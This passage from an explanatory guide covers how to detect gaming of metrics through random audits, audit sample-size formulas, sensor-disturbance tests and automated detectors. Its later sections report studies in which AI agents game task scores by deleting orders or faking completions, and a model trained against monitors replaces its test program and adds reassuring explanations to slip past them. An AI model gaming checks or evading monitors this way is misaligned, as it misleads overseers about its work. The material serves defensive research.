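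The US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (2025) also found that pollution had been underreported. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports that the auditors found soot rose by about 4 percent when certain daily monitors were down, and by 9 percent when monitors on a three-day schedule were off. Nearly 36 percent of the sites with intermittent monitors had worse air on average when the monitors were offline. That last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference the auditors counted, since chance alone would make the air look slightly worse at about half of all sites.

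These measurements are in real use, and the ones optimizing for them are probably people. Zou's evidence is stronger because a satellite is an independent check, since a city can't switch it off or choose when it passes.

Choosing the monitoring days at random would cost little more. Suppose a factory's pollution is 8 with its filters on and 14 with them off, and it runs them only on every sixth day, when the monitor is on. The monitor measures an average of 8, while the true average is 13. If the monitor ran equally often but on secret, random days, it would measure about 13, and the factory would have to run its filters every day to bring that figure down to 8.

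The place and conditions of a test matter as much as its timing. A tester can draw them at random from the full range of normal use, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Europe's on-road emissions test does this in part. Random conditions make results noisier and harder to compare, so it helps to keep one fixed test for comparison and judge the system on the varied ones. The tester should make the draw after the design is final, and the optimizer should not be able to see it in advance.

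### 5. Audit random cases with an independent check

In an audit, someone compares a recorded result with an independent check. In the workshop, an inspector could check a randomly chosen bench with a portable dust meter.

The number of audits depends on how rare the gaming is. If a fraction d of all records is gamed, the chance that n random audits find at least one gamed record is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

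Disease researchers use the same formula to decide how many animals to test, for instance in *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals*. For a 2 percent gaming rate and a 95 percent chance of finding a case, we need 0.98ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. This gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

so it takes 149 audits.

| Share of records gamed | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
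|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 149 audits are clean, the gaming rate is probably below about 2 percent, but it may not be zero. The rule of three, a shortcut, gives nearly the same limit, 3/149. Estimating the rate requires more audits than finding a single case of gaming. To measure a rate of 2 percent to within 1 percentage point, an auditor would need to check about 750 cases.

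The formula also assumes that the check never misses a gamed record. If it detects only 80 percent of them, the share of records it can detect as gamed falls from 2 to 1.6 percent, and the auditor needs 186 cases. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* reviews formulas for imperfect tests like this. The check can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest records, 149 audits will produce one or two flags even without any gaming, so each flag needs further investigation.

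These audits fail if the optimizer can tell which cases will be audited, because it can behave well in those and game the rest. If it recognises every audit, no number of audits will catch the gaming. If it recognises nine out of ten, gaming appears in only 0.2 percent of audited cases. The chance that 149 audits find at least one instance then falls from 95 to 26 percent, and getting back to 95 percent takes about 1,500 audits.

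The best protection is to choose which cases to audit after the optimizer has finished with them. This requires lasting evidence from every case, such as video, raw sensor data or a stored sample. When the evidence doesn't last, the auditor has to arrive without warning and leave everything else about the case unchanged.

Auditors can save effort by focusing on the records where gaming brings the largest benefit. Suppose that 2 percent of all records are gamed, and half of those are among the top 10 percent of scores. The gaming rate in that group is then 10 percent, so 29 random audits there have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gamed record. Some audits should still cover the other records, or an optimizer could learn to keep its gamed scores just below the top group.

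The auditor must be independent too. China had outside firms run its air monitoring stations to prevent local interference. But an outside firm can also have reasons to please the city it measures, so *Strategic Capture of Monitors* compares the stations' readings with satellite data.

### 6. Watch for signs of gaming, and disturb the sensor

Audits take time, so the operator of a running system also needs quicker signs of trouble. Each of these has an innocent explanation as well:

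| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but the independent check doesn't | the check is too noisy to show a small gain | how small a gain it could detect |
| Readings vary less than before | control has improved | whether a second sensor is steadier too |
| Readings crowd just inside a limit | the system is saving money within the rules | the sensor's accuracy near the limit |
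| Exclusions grow | an instrument is wearing out | the reasons, for each version |
| Gains vanish after recalibration | the new calibration is wrong | a reference instrument |

An auditor can judge whether readings crowd against a limit by counting those in two narrow bands, one on each side. If 60 fall just inside the limit and 20 just outside, chance is unlikely to be the reason, because if both sides were equally likely, each count would typically differ from 40 by only 4 or 5. But a cost-saving controller that obeys its limits, as BCOOLER was meant to, produces the same pattern.

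A deliberate disturbance test can separate some of these explanations. The tester shifts a sensor's reading by a known amount and watches how the optimizer responds. Suppose the fan program must keep the dust reading at 20, and the tester adds 4 units to whatever the sensor reports. The program reacts until the reading is back at 20. It must have removed 4 units from the reading, either by cleaning the air or by acting on the sensor:

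fall in the room's dust + fall at the sensor alone = 4.

A portable meter elsewhere in the room measures the first term. If its reading falls by 4, the program is cleaning the air. If the reading doesn't change, the program is probably blowing air at the sensor. If it falls by 1, only a quarter of the response reached the people in the room.

Adding a constant to the dust reading shouldn't change the behavior of a program that only minimizes that reading. The tester can instead raise the reading only while the fan beside the sensor is running, by enough to cancel the fan's effect. A program that relied on the fan will gradually stop using it, while one that never used it will continue as before.

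The test can also show whether a check is still independent. If the tester shifts the audit meter and the program changes its behaviour, information from the audits is reaching the program.

A few precautions make the test safer and more reliable:

- Shift the reading in the direction that makes conditions look worse, so that the system errs on the safe side.
- Leave the separate safety sensors alone.
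- Keep records from the test out of the training data.
- Repeat the test at random times. If hourly averages on the portable meter typically vary by 1 unit, eight hours with the shift and eight without will measure the response to within about 1 unit either way.

Adding a shift to the measurement in software tests only the steps after that point. Feeding the sensor air with a known amount of dust also tests the sensor. IEC 61511 requires similar tests for some computers in safety systems, with engineers deliberately inserting faults. The same clause of the 2003 edition bars those computers from using artificial intelligence.

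### 7. Stop, repair, discard and retrain

The operator should decide before the system starts how to respond if someone finds gaming, because a rising score makes it tempting to put off a response. When a plant finds a dangerous fault, the IEC lets it either move the process to a safe state or keep running while technicians make the repair within a set time. If the faulty part had no backup, the plant also needs temporary protection at least as good as what it lost. If the repair isn't finished in time, the process has to go to a safe state.

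For an optimized system, the safe state is usually an older version or a set of hand-written rules. The operator should first stop the optimizer from learning and then repair the measurement path, because retraining before the repair would teach the system to game the measurement in the same way again.

The operator next has to find out which data are tainted. Gaming may have begun long before anyone noticed it, so the suspect period starts at the last audit that gave good evidence the measurement was working. The operator can use the repaired measurement to rescore old cases whose raw evidence survives. The remaining suspect scores should stay out of training, but the operator should keep a copy for the investigation.

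Retraining should start from a version that predates the suspect period, since later versions may have learned to game the measurement. The retrained version needs its own audits, and anyone who relied on the old figures needs the corrected ones.

### What the steps cost

If each audit takes 20 minutes, one person needs about 50 hours to do 149 of them. Cursor can release a new coding model every five hours, so ten versions could come out before they finished. Looking for a gaming rate of 0.1 percent would take about 1,000 hours. A team that releases often can combine audits from several versions to find persistent faults, but it needs a faster check for each release.

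Extra sensors also fail. If each of three sensors has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, there is about a 3 percent chance that at least one is. The plant has more repairs to make and more conflicting readings to investigate, and sometimes the independent check will be the one that is wrong.

For a small or low-stakes system, the full procedure may be more trouble than the gaming it prevents. Almost anyone can manage the list of links and a sound exclusion rule, but random audits and separate sensors make more sense where a false reading could injure people or move a lot of money.

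### How well automated detectors work

Automated detectors promise to check every case quickly. Recent studies have measured their mistakes, mostly in simulations and research tasks with no real users.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested six detectors together on simulated games, robots and navigation tasks. Experts had labelled 2,156 attempts and judged that 21.3 percent involved gaming. The detectors found 81.7 percent of the gamed attempts, and 78.4 percent of the attempts they flagged were gamed.

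The second figure depends on how common gaming is. These results imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6 percent of honest attempts. If 2 percent of attempts were gamed, 1,000 attempts would produce about 16 correct flags and 60 false ones, so only about 21 percent of the flags would be right. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more gaming. Shihab and colleagues estimate that one such threshold would raise the share of correct flags in their data to 85 to 90 percent but lower the share of gaming found to 65 to 70 percent.

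Some of Shihab and colleagues' detectors compare the score with the true objective, which a simulation can supply. A factory or website that had this information for every case would have little need for the detector. The researchers warn that their detectors may perform worse in production.

Gaming is hard to tell from honest failure, because an incompetent system can also score higher than it deserves. To study this problem, *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) used a simulated office task in which an AI agent had to match orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete, so it could cheat by removing orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. Kezendirane replayed each attempt, undid any such step and checked whether the score fell.

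Language models then read the records of 60 attempts. The table shows the results for 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Gaming caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge by the effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given a list of two forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by the effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
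| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Depending on its instructions, the small Llama model either missed most of the gaming or flagged most of the honest failures. Gemini did better on the same records, though 14 cases give only a rough estimate. The two rules did best, as expected, because Kezendirane had written them for exactly these two tricks.

In a third trick, which neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned, the agent added and completed extra orders to raise its percentage. Gemini usually described this correctly but didn't flag it in any of 30 scripted examples. The Llama model checked 25 of these examples and 25 similar honest attempts. It flagged all of the examples and none of the honest attempts, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. When it received extra evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest attempts. Both models are small or lightweight,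 so these results don't show what the strongest models can do.

A builder can therefore use fixed rules to catch known tricks, a language model to look for others, and random audits to find what both miss. Records of what a program did are usually better evidence than the program's own description. Kezendirane's review of earlier work cites a detector called BenchShield that used such records and reached 96 percent accuracy. It also cites a finding that leading models missed subtle dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when those actions followed a very long stretch of harmless activity, so splitting long records into shorter pieces may help.

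Detectors can also look for when gaming begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), monitors examined three answers at each of 16 points in a training run. They reported a starting point only if later answers supported the suspicion. This should reduce false alarms, but waiting for the later answers delays detection.

### When the check becomes a target

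A team with a good detector will want to use it in training to penalise whatever it flags. The detector then becomes part of the score, so training can reward bad behaviour that the detector misses.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model to write code and penalised it whenever a monitor detected cheating. The model could cheat by replacing the program that tested its answers. One monitor was a larger language model that read the answers, and another checked the small model's internal activity for signs of cheating. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, and most of the training runs still ended in cheating. The model had learned to produce cheating answers that the monitors didn't flag, for example by adding reassuring explanations.

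The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but it can learn that a certain kind of explanation usually gets past a real monitor. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it.

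Monitors can still be useful in training. A coding monitor trained on examples of the same kind of cheating suppressed it, and better-designed monitors reduced gaming in two other tasks, involving medical advice and short biographies. But even the coding monitor created pressure towards evading detection. In new training runs, the model's internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the monitor's score, although cheating never became common.

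An audit can also lose its independence without being part of the reward, because using it to choose among versions of a system optimizes for the audit score. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one that scores best on the audit. If the audit's random error is typically 1 point, the released version will look about 1.9 points better than it is.

A team can use one check for training, another for choosing a version, and a third only for the final audit. If the system fails that audit and the team uses the results to fix it, the next audit needs new cases and preferably a different check.
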